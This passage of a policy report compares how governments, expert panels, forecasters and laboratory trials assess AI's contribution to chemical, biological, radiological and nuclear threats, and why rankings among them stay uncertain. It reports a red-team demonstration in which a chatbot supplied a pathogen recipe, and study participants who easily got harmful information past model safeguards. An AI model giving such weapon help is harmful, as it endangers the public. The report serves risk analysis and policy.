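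DHS later brought its terrorism risk assessments into a broader programme on CBRN hazards. Public documents do not show whether DHS still follows the two-year cycle it promised in 2008, or how it now accounts for AI.

### How Britain scores its risks

Britain publishes much more than the United States. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), issued on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment. The register contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from government, industry, universities and charities then review it.

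Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) according to the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. A radiological attack can therefore score highly even if it kills few people.

They also score likelihood from 1 to 5. The score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The same score therefore means a higher yearly chance for an attack than for a flood or a pandemic. The last two columns below show the official bands converted into yearly chances, assuming that the chance stays the same from year to year.

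| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accident or natural hazard | Yearly chance, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13% |

This affects how biological attack compares with natural disease. The government rates the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 4. The Record reported that the 2023 register also rated a larger-scale CBRN attack as catastrophic, with a 1–5% chance, or a likelihood of 3. Although the pandemic looks clearly more likely on the chart, the yearly probability ranges overlap, at 1–5.6% for the pandemic and 0.5–2.5% for the attack. The pandemic may well be more likely, but the scores alone do not establish that.

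The impact scale has a ceiling, which matters even more for weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 edition associated the top score with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people would therefore get the same impact score as a disease that killed 500,000. The lower scores separate events more finely. In the 2026 register, a moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. These scores help emergency planners judge whether local services could cope, but they are poorly suited to helping a minister decide which of two catastrophic threats to prioritize.

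### Where CBRN attacks sit in the register

In 2026 the British government lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks among the country's most significant risks, as numbers 7, 8 and 9, under terrorist and state threats. It separates them by scale rather than by weapon. Number 7 covers smaller attacks, and in an earlier edition the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* explained that its score was an average of several scenarios. The public register therefore ranks CBRN attacks against floods and power cuts, but does not rank the four types of attack against one another. *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* also judged terrorists more likely to use knives, vehicles or home-made explosives.

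The UK government's older *National Security Risk Assessment* factsheet also ranked a CBRN attack by another state or its proxy below major natural hazards such as an influenza pandemic. It put the attack in the second tier and the hazards in the first.

Biological risks still rank well ahead in Britain, largely because of natural disease. The worst-case pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A high score for pandemics supports spending on all-hazards measures that also protect against biological weapons. Chemical and radiological weapons have no natural counterpart that would strengthen defences against them in the same way.

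The government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version. Professional Security noted that an earlier edition described attacks on the United Kingdom and its partners but gave them no scores for likelihood or impact. The 2026 guide lists only one nuclear war scenario among the most significant risks, a "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". AI in another country's early-warning system could contribute to such a miscalculation. The guide does not list a nuclear exchange involving the United Kingdom or its allies, the risk that would matter most to British ministers.

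### AI as a chronic risk

British officials keep AI out of the main scoring. They assess it by a separate method as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually over many years. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) describes 26 such risks. It has separate entries for AI and engineering biology, and AI-assisted work on a pathogen would fall under both.

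The officials responsible for each emergency must also show how AI and other chronic risks could make it worse. This is a sensible approach for ranking weapons, because AI then changes an attack's score instead of being ranked as a separate threat. The guide's example is that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. It gives no comparable example for CBRN attacks, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI has moved these attacks up the ranking, or which weapon accounts for the change.

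The House of Lords National Resilience Committee is more alarmed in *Are we ready?* It cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who has said that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The committee complains that Britain plans for one emergency at a time and is unprepared for several at once. This is a fair criticism of planning around a list of risks, because a small chemical attack during a power cut and a flood of forged news reports could be worse than its individual score suggests.

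### Whether the register moves money

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* notes that the register is a planning tool, not a prediction. Like other risk grids, it does not show how far spending could reduce each risk. Government action can change the list, though. In 2026 officials removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had become less reliant on Russian gas.

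Ministers use the register to justify spending. The minister responsible for the UK government's biological security strategy writes in its annual report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), that biological risks "regularly top" the register, and calls for investment now. Defence Online (2026) reported about £1 billion for health protection and £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres, announced alongside the new register. This is the closest link between a British ranking and a budget, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused the spending, because COVID-19 had given ministers enough reason to fund laboratories whatever score a pandemic received.

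### RAND's comparison without a common score

Congress required a broader assessment in 2022. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, DHS and its emergency management agency had to assess the risk over the next 30 years of events that could cause human extinction or seriously set back civilisation worldwide. They commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND operates. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

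Congress did some of the ranking in the law itself. It named the six areas and defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm civilisation "at the global scale", according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Chemical and radiological weapons are not among the six, and neither could easily cause harm on that scale. Biological weapons are covered under pandemics, which in the law include those caused by synthetic biology as well as natural ones. A government that used only this assessment would learn nothing about the chemical attacks it is most likely to face.

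For AI, RAND's researchers asked what the risk is, how it might change over the next decade, and what governments have done or could do about it. They compared threats by the kinds of harm, the uncertainty and how each risk is changing, rather than reducing them to a single score. RAND concluded that overall global catastrophic risk has been rising in recent years and will probably rise further in the coming decade. The exceptions are the risks from supervolcanoes and objects from space, which human activity does little to increase.

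RAND's treatment of AI shows why a common score would have been hard to construct. AI has its own chapter, as a separate threat like a supervolcano would, but in it the researchers examine nuclear war and pandemics as harms that AI could bring about, along with environmental damage, the breakdown of social and economic systems, and humanity's loss of control over its own affairs. If an analyst added up the expected deaths from each of the six threats, a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help could be counted twice. Correcting for this would require estimating how much of the nuclear or pandemic risk comes from AI, which is among the least certain figures in the comparison.

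The result avoids the false precision of an exact ranking, but is less useful for setting a budget. A minister can learn from it that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI are all serious and rising, but not which one to fund next. RAND did not divide a budget among the threats, and no spending decision can be confidently traced to its assessment.

### The 2024 study of AI and CBRN threats

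DHS also studied how AI affects these weapons. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the department 180 days to examine how people might misuse AI to develop or use CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter them. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its report in April 2024, and DHS released it that June.

The office treated AI as a factor that changes the other threats. It warned that wider access to AI could make attacks easier for people at every level of skill, and that gaps in the rules on biological and chemical research could increase the danger. When DHS released the report, the head of the office singled out chemical and biological threats. The report mainly recommended cooperation, such as regular exchanges between government, AI developers and scientists, and shared guidance on reducing the risks.

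The study covers all four weapon types but doesn't rank them or estimate how much AI adds to each. This was a reasonable choice in 2024, when there was little evidence for such estimates. The study gave officials a list of things to do but didn't indicate which weapon to address first.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration later proposed breaking up the office that had written the study. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 still addressed some of the study's concerns. It called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Many researchers and companies had been asking for both, so the study cannot be credited with either, and no budget line can be traced to it. The study's findings could have been most useful inside the integrated CBRN assessment, where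 analysts could have adjusted the branches for each weapon and seen whether the ranking changed, but no public document shows that anyone tried this.

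## What surveys of experts say

Official US and British assessments leave open how much AI adds to the threat from each type of weapon, and there are few past cases to learn from. Several research groups have therefore used expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. Some surveyed weapons specialists and others surveyed AI specialists, and the two kinds of expert emphasise different dangers, partly because they were asked different questions.

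### A study of weapons specialists

Bajema and Zarka designed their study for officials who have to rank threats and divide resources among them. They worked on it for a year and looked five to ten years ahead. Their team reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions, and held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry examined the findings and sketched near-term scenarios. The survey covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons stage by stage. Some questions used a fixed scale and others asked for comments, and the results filled more than 200 pages.

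Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise and interests. Most core nuclear questions received 20 to 42 answers, the biological ones 29 to 53, and the chemical ones 17 to 34. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka favoured people who advise or support government decision-makers because they considered much of the published writing speculative.

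The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It speeds up the work of people who already have skills, money and equipment, and does far less for beginners. By weapon and stage, the main findings were:

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Some help with simulation and design where good data exist; little for states with mature designs | The greatest help, with new ideas and with searching the science | Strong agreement that AI can help predict toxicity |
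| Acquisition | No substitute for fissile material | Some guidance for less experienced groups; controls on dangerous material remain | Among the stages where AI helps most |
| Production | Small gains, mainly in non-nuclear parts | Disputed | More efficient processes, but full automation is far off |
| Weaponisation | Some help with design, limited by secrecy and the need for experience | Little help, and little data to learn from | Expert chemists still needed |
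| Delivery | Better guidance and targeting | Help with planning; outcomes remain unpredictable | Help with planning |

For a newcomer to nuclear weapons, the difficulty of getting fissile material still outweighs any help AI gives with design. In biology, AI helps most in the early stages, and the hardest obstacles come later, in keeping a living agent effective outside the laboratory. Chemical weapons have no single obstacle as firm as getting fissile material, but the older agents already work, so there is little reason to design new ones.

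The study does not settle how much AI helps with biological production. Survey respondents thought AI and automation would be a major help in scaling up, especially for well-resourced programmes, but the trends the team identified with its workshop experts include only a limited effect at that stage. The difference is important because an alarming experiment does not become a weapon until production is scaled up.

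Bajema and Zarka publish no overall ranking of the three types of weapon, but they write that AI may change the development of nuclear weapons less than that of biological or chemical ones. Their main nuclear concern is the use of AI in early warning and targeting, where several nuclear-armed states are already testing or deploying it.

Experts expect states with expertise and secret data to gain the most from AI overall. In biology and chemistry, the workshop trends also include a large gain for people with intermediate skills, such as scientists who know their subject but have never made a weapon. Many of the experts interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. States face a different obstacle, because their AI engineers and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams. If people with intermediate skills do gain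 the most, a government should worry less about the general public and more about a much smaller number of trained people, many of whom would be using public models.

### The nearest threats

Respondents judged disinformation and help with planning an operation to be the most immediate dangers for all three types of weapon. They agreed almost completely on the danger of false reports during a biological attack. Another trend from the workshop is that a faked chemical attack, or one blamed on the wrong party, could have more effect than a real one.

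The finding that disinformation is the nearest threat is useful for a budget but does little to rank the weapons, because disinformation accompanies each of them. It supports spending on shared defences, such as a trusted way for officials to reach the public quickly. Disinformation comes first because it is easy and people already spread it, but the worst outcomes still require a weapon or a nuclear crisis.

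### Does neglecting intent inflate the biological threat?

Bajema and Zarka argue, partly from their interviews, that neglecting intent inflates estimates of the biological threat. Interviewees commonly complained that analysts credit attackers with more inventiveness than history supports. Most armed groups, and many states, stay with methods they know, and three decades of easier access to information about biological weapons have done little to change that. States' aims have also shifted from battlefield use of disease towards covert or deniable operations.

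This argument changes the order of the threats only if groups are less likely to want biological weapons than the others. Suppose AI put both a biological and a chemical attack within reach of 1,000 groups, and one group in 1,000 wanted the biological weapon while one in 100 wanted the chemical one. An analyst who counted only capable groups would rate the two threats as equally likely, but one group would attempt a biological attack and ten would attempt a chemical one. If one group in 100 wanted each weapon, ignoring intent would exaggerate both threats equally and leave their order unchanged.

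There is some reason to think intent differs between chemical and biological weapons, since both states and armed groups have used chemical weapons. Accidental nuclear escalation does not depend on anyone wanting a new weapon, so its rank is unaffected. The argument therefore lowers the estimated likelihood of a biological attack relative to both a chemical attack and accidental nuclear escalation. It does not reduce the harm a biological attack could do, and a contagious agent could kill so many more people than a chemical one that biological weapons might still rank first. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that state biological programmes are almost always secret, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence that few states are interested.

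### How much weight the answers can bear

The chemical samples are very small. If 17 people split ten to seven, two changes of mind would reverse the majority. In a random sample, a 50% result would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points with 17 people and about 13 with 53. The respondents were not randomly sampled, so the real uncertainty is greater. The published appendix also reports the answers in phrases such as "most respondents agreed", without scores, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one.

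A bigger difficulty for ranking is that a different group of experts answered about each weapon. When nuclear specialists expect "incremental" gains and biologists expect "major" ones, the biological gain may really be larger, or the two professions may use words differently. Asking everyone about every weapon would remove this problem, but many would be judging weapons they had never studied.

Government advisers know the practical obstacles better than most writers on AI do. But they have spent their careers in fields where those obstacles held, and Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of nuclear technology can make nuclear experts complacent about AI. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which paid for the study, works against all these weapons, so it benefits from a conclusion that none should be neglected. This is not evidence that the agency influenced the result, and the paper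 carries a disclaimer that its views are not the agency's.

Because the study was complete by September 2025, respondents cannot have known any model released since, and most of them probably had the models of 2024 and early 2025 in mind. The judgements were already several months old when the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation posted Bajema and Zarka's paper on its website, where diplomats could find it, in January 2026. Fissile material will be just as hard to make next year, but the limits on what a novice can do are less likely to last. Bajema and Zarka expect that better robots, and models that match human knowledge in every field, would weaken those limits.

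### What AI specialists fear

AI specialists give a more alarming picture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most senior. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

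The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to loss of control over AI, and rated the severity of those they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. "Catastrophic" harm, the top level, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

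Each expert rated risks under two possible futures. In the first, business as usual, governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 in this future and a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Only AI with dangerous capabilities had a higher chance, at 21.5%. In the second future, governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, and the panel put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12%. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

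### Why the score cannot rank the weapons

The category includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, large explosives and all four CBRN weapons. Many different combinations of risks could produce the same 21%. Here are two invented ones, which assume for simplicity that no two catastrophes happen together:

| Source of catastrophe by 2030 (invented figures) | Mostly cyber | Mostly biological |
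|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 17% | 4% |
| Biological weapons | 2% | 13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 3% |
| Autonomous and other weapons | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 21% | 21% |

A government would have a strong reason to move money into biodefence if it believed the "mostly biological" figures, but little reason if it believed the "mostly cyber" ones. The total does not help it choose between the two sets of figures.

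The experts' comments suggest that cyberattacks account for much of the score. Saeri and colleagues published five excerpts on this category, chosen partly for being representative. Four are mainly about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biology and chemistry only in passing. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would pass the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe even if nobody died. Such losses count the same as a million deaths on this scale, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent.

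The scale is also poorly suited to comparing weapons. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would count as severe, so the 21% figure leaves out the chemical attacks that governments are most likely to face. The top level, like the top impact score in Britain's register, does not distinguish a nuclear war from a much smaller epidemic.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category is broad, running from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. They write that splitting it would have made an already long survey unmanageable. They also point out that AI help in making a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities too, so nobody should add the two scores together.

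A finance ministry could not use the fall from 21% to 12% as an estimate of what safeguards can achieve. The researchers did not specify the measures or their cost, and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The improvement might come entirely from better computer security and leave the biological risk unchanged. Saeri and colleagues add that risks with high scores have more room to fall.

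The 21% may also be too high. Some panel members nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Their range of 15.1% to 27.5% shows how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, but it does not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

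### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much narrower question, and the answers can be used directly to calculate risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the year as 2028.

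The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. When asked to assume that language models had reached several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the experts gave a median estimate of 1.5%. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum that counts, the expected toll would rise from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

Conditional forecasts are useful in a field that changes so quickly because an expert who is wrong about when models will reach an ability can still be right about what would follow. Officials can move from the lower forecast to the higher one when a test shows that models have reached that ability. But a good test score may not mean that a model can help with real laboratory work, and the experts had to guess how closely the two are linked.

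Williams and colleagues also asked how safeguards would change the risk. A safeguard that acts only on language models can remove at most the risk that the models add, which on these figures is 1.2 percentage points a year. A measure that made dangerous material harder to obtain could also reduce the 0.3% baseline risk. This is a reason to compare the two kinds of measure instead of assuming that a risk from AI has to be addressed through AI.

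### A forecast checked against a trial

In a later round, the institute compared some predictions with a real result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked them to predict how novices would do in a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Some novices could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet.

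The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual success rates were about 5% and 7%, with no statistically significant difference between them. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%. The virologists' biggest mistake was to greatly overestimate what beginners could do even without AI. This fits Bajema and Zarka's point about tacit knowledge, since people who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn.

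After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question had changed slightly since the earlier study and now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. It covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so attacks account for only part of the 0.2%.

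Parry and colleagues also asked what it would mean if a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The median risk would then be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore slightly more than double the risk. This would be expected if laboratory work is only part of the development pathway and most people who could complete it do not want to hurt anyone.

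Forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The spread narrowed after people saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, which is encouraging, although a group can also converge on a wrong answer. Parry and colleagues caution that the comparison between types of forecaster rests on small groups and a single trial. They also mention that AI has improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected. So a forecaster could overestimate how much today's models help a beginner in the laboratory and still underestimate how fast the models will improve.

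### Why the panels seem to disagree

Much of the gap between a 21% chance of catastrophe in five years and a 0.2% chance of a major outbreak in one year comes from differences in the questions. Even the institute's higher conditional figure, 1.5% a year, is only about 7% over five years. It also covers epidemics with as few as 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the AI specialists' threshold, and epidemics in which AI played no part. If the biologists and forecasters are roughly right, biological weapons can account for only a minor share of the 21%, and most of the rest would have to come from cyberattacks or other weapons.

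Survey results also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 60%, the average is 6.9% and the median is 1%. An average gives weight to a worried minority who may have seen something the others missed, but it also lets a few extreme answers dominate. A government that compares an average for one threat with a median for another could rank them in the wrong order.

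The remaining difference is in emphasis. Bajema and Zarka asked weapons specialists what AI adds to a particular task, and they emphasized materials, skill and the advantages of states. The AI specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues were asked how bad things might get, and focused on competition between developers and how fast models are gaining abilities. Somebody could consistently believe both that AI gives only modest help at each stage of making a weapon and that attacks of all kinds, including cyberattacks, have a substantial chance of causing a disaster by 2030. The weapons specialists are probably better judges of which obstacles still hold, and the AI specialists of how soon the tools will change. Neither panel estimated the likelihood and harm of all four CBRN weapons on one scale, which a ranking requires.

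Both panels rated false information highly. The AI specialists placed it among the five most severe risks, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, though they were rating inadvertent falsehoods in general, not those that might accompany an attack. That two panels with such different backgrounds had similar concerns modestly supports treating false information as a shared problem.

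In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew up a research agenda for the US Department of War, which is rapidly adopting AI for its own purposes. The agenda is based on five RAND workshops that brought together experts in AI safety and experts in deterring CBRN attacks. They write that AI could improve detection and decisions in a crisis, but could also help states and smaller groups develop more sophisticated or more destabilising weapons.

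Hersman and colleagues set priorities for research, including better ways to assess risk, manage crises and deter attacks, with a particular focus on competition between the United States and China. They include radiological weapons, which Bajema and Zarka left out. A minister could not use a research agenda to decide which weapon to fund defences against this year. But because Hersman and colleagues emphasise rivalry between states, they do cover a risk that forecasts of a single epidemic leave out, that one government's use of AI for defence may look threatening to another and prompt it to respond.

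## What tests of AI models measure, and for which weapons

Tests record how an AI model, or a person using one, performs on a task, whereas surveys record what experts believe AI can do. No one can safely or lawfully ask volunteers to build a weapon of mass destruction, so every test measures something easier to study, and someone has to judge how much we can infer from the result about a real attack.

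### Questions, red teams and trials

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Specialists write the questions, and researchers compare the model's score with those of trained people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments, cites a benchmark on which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Companies can repeat a benchmark with every new model, which makes it good for tracking change over time, but it cannot show whether someone with no laboratory experience would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or follow a correct one successfully.

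In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, as an attacker might. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes a 2023 briefing to White House officials by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector. He brought a sealed container of test tubes holding ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration showed what a model would tell an expert who knew what to ask and could judge the answers. It had no comparison group, so it didn't show how much Casagrande could have worked out without the chatbot, or how far a beginner would have got with it.

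In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with the internet alone, give both groups the same tasks, and treat the difference in their results as the uplift from AI. These trials are slow and expensive, and they use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who test or publish anything more realistic may break national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of the evidence on how states use AI.

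Companies combine these designs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and compare the scores with levels chosen in advance. If the scores are inconclusive, the company's safety advisers can ask for red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a request, and treats each result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

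### A laboratory trial of novices

The trial that most forecasters misjudged is the largest of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

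Each participant worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did.

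| Result | With AI | Internet only | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No |
| Completed the cell-growing task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | No, but close |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Yes |

People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. On the DNA assembly task, however, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than those without it.

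Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Written advice may be a poor substitute for watching someone do the work. Between weeks two and eight, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much, so Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that it helped. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

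### Why both camps cite the trial

People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to the trial's main result. Novices who used the models were no more likely to finish than those who didn't, even though the models did well on biology benchmarks. The trial was also easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they did separate tasks, some of them simplified, instead of one continuous project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, complete the whole project, and then weaponise and deliver the product.

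The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

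The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The width of the interval matters most for a ranking. In the earlier invented budget, where the probability of a biological attack is 0.01% a year, the first $100 million averts 2 expected deaths a year if the government spends it on biology, 3 on chemical attack and 5 on nuclear escalation. If AI multiplies the biological probability by 1.42 and leaves the other threats unchanged, spending on biology averts 2.8 deaths and still ranks last. If AI multiplies it by 2.62, spending on biology averts 5.2 and ranks first. The trial is therefore too imprecise to determine the order, even on the crude assumption that AI helps attackers as much as it helps people doing harmless laboratory work.

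### Knowing and doing

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

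This study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and 47 people with a science background did the coding tasks, usually one each. But the lowest plausible estimate of AI's effect in this study is about as large as the highest in the laboratory trial. One study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks, but together they suggest that AI helps beginners much more with knowing what to do than with doing it. AI would therefore most affect a weapon for which knowledge was the main obstacle, though none of the four CBRN weapons quite fits that description.

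Companies' own trials have had similar results for planning. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with eight to ten people.

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using the models of 2026, partly because a trial takes months and the models change while it runs. Hong and colleagues gave participants OpenAI's GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, about two weeks before their trial ended, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Newer models had overtaken both by the time they published in February 2026. A government that waits for such trials will always be ranking threats from last year's models. Benchmark results are more recent, but they are weaker evidence of what people can do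 in a laboratory with a model's help.

### What it means when a model reaches a threshold

Companies use thresholds to turn test results into decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model has Critical capability if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons.

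The difference between known and novel weapons matters for a ranking. Help with known weapons mainly raises the likelihood of an attack, because more people might attempt one. Help with novel weapons raises the maximum possible harm, so it could increase the consequences as well. An event tree may then need a new branch ending in a higher death toll.

In 2025, the three leading American developers took precautions before they had proof of danger, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having High capability, though it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant thresholds. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

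An early warning is meant to come before a model reaches the threshold. In July 2026, Google DeepMind vice president Helen King said that no model had yet reached it, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She cited the company's own evaluations and said the company would not launch such a model without suitable safeguards.

A minister should not read these decisions as measurements of risk. When a company adds safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model would seriously help an attacker, plausibility in Lohn's sense is high, but belief may still be low. That is a sound reason for caution with a product but a weaker reason to move money from chemical to biological defence, particularly if nobody has tested as thoroughly whether models help with chemical weapons.

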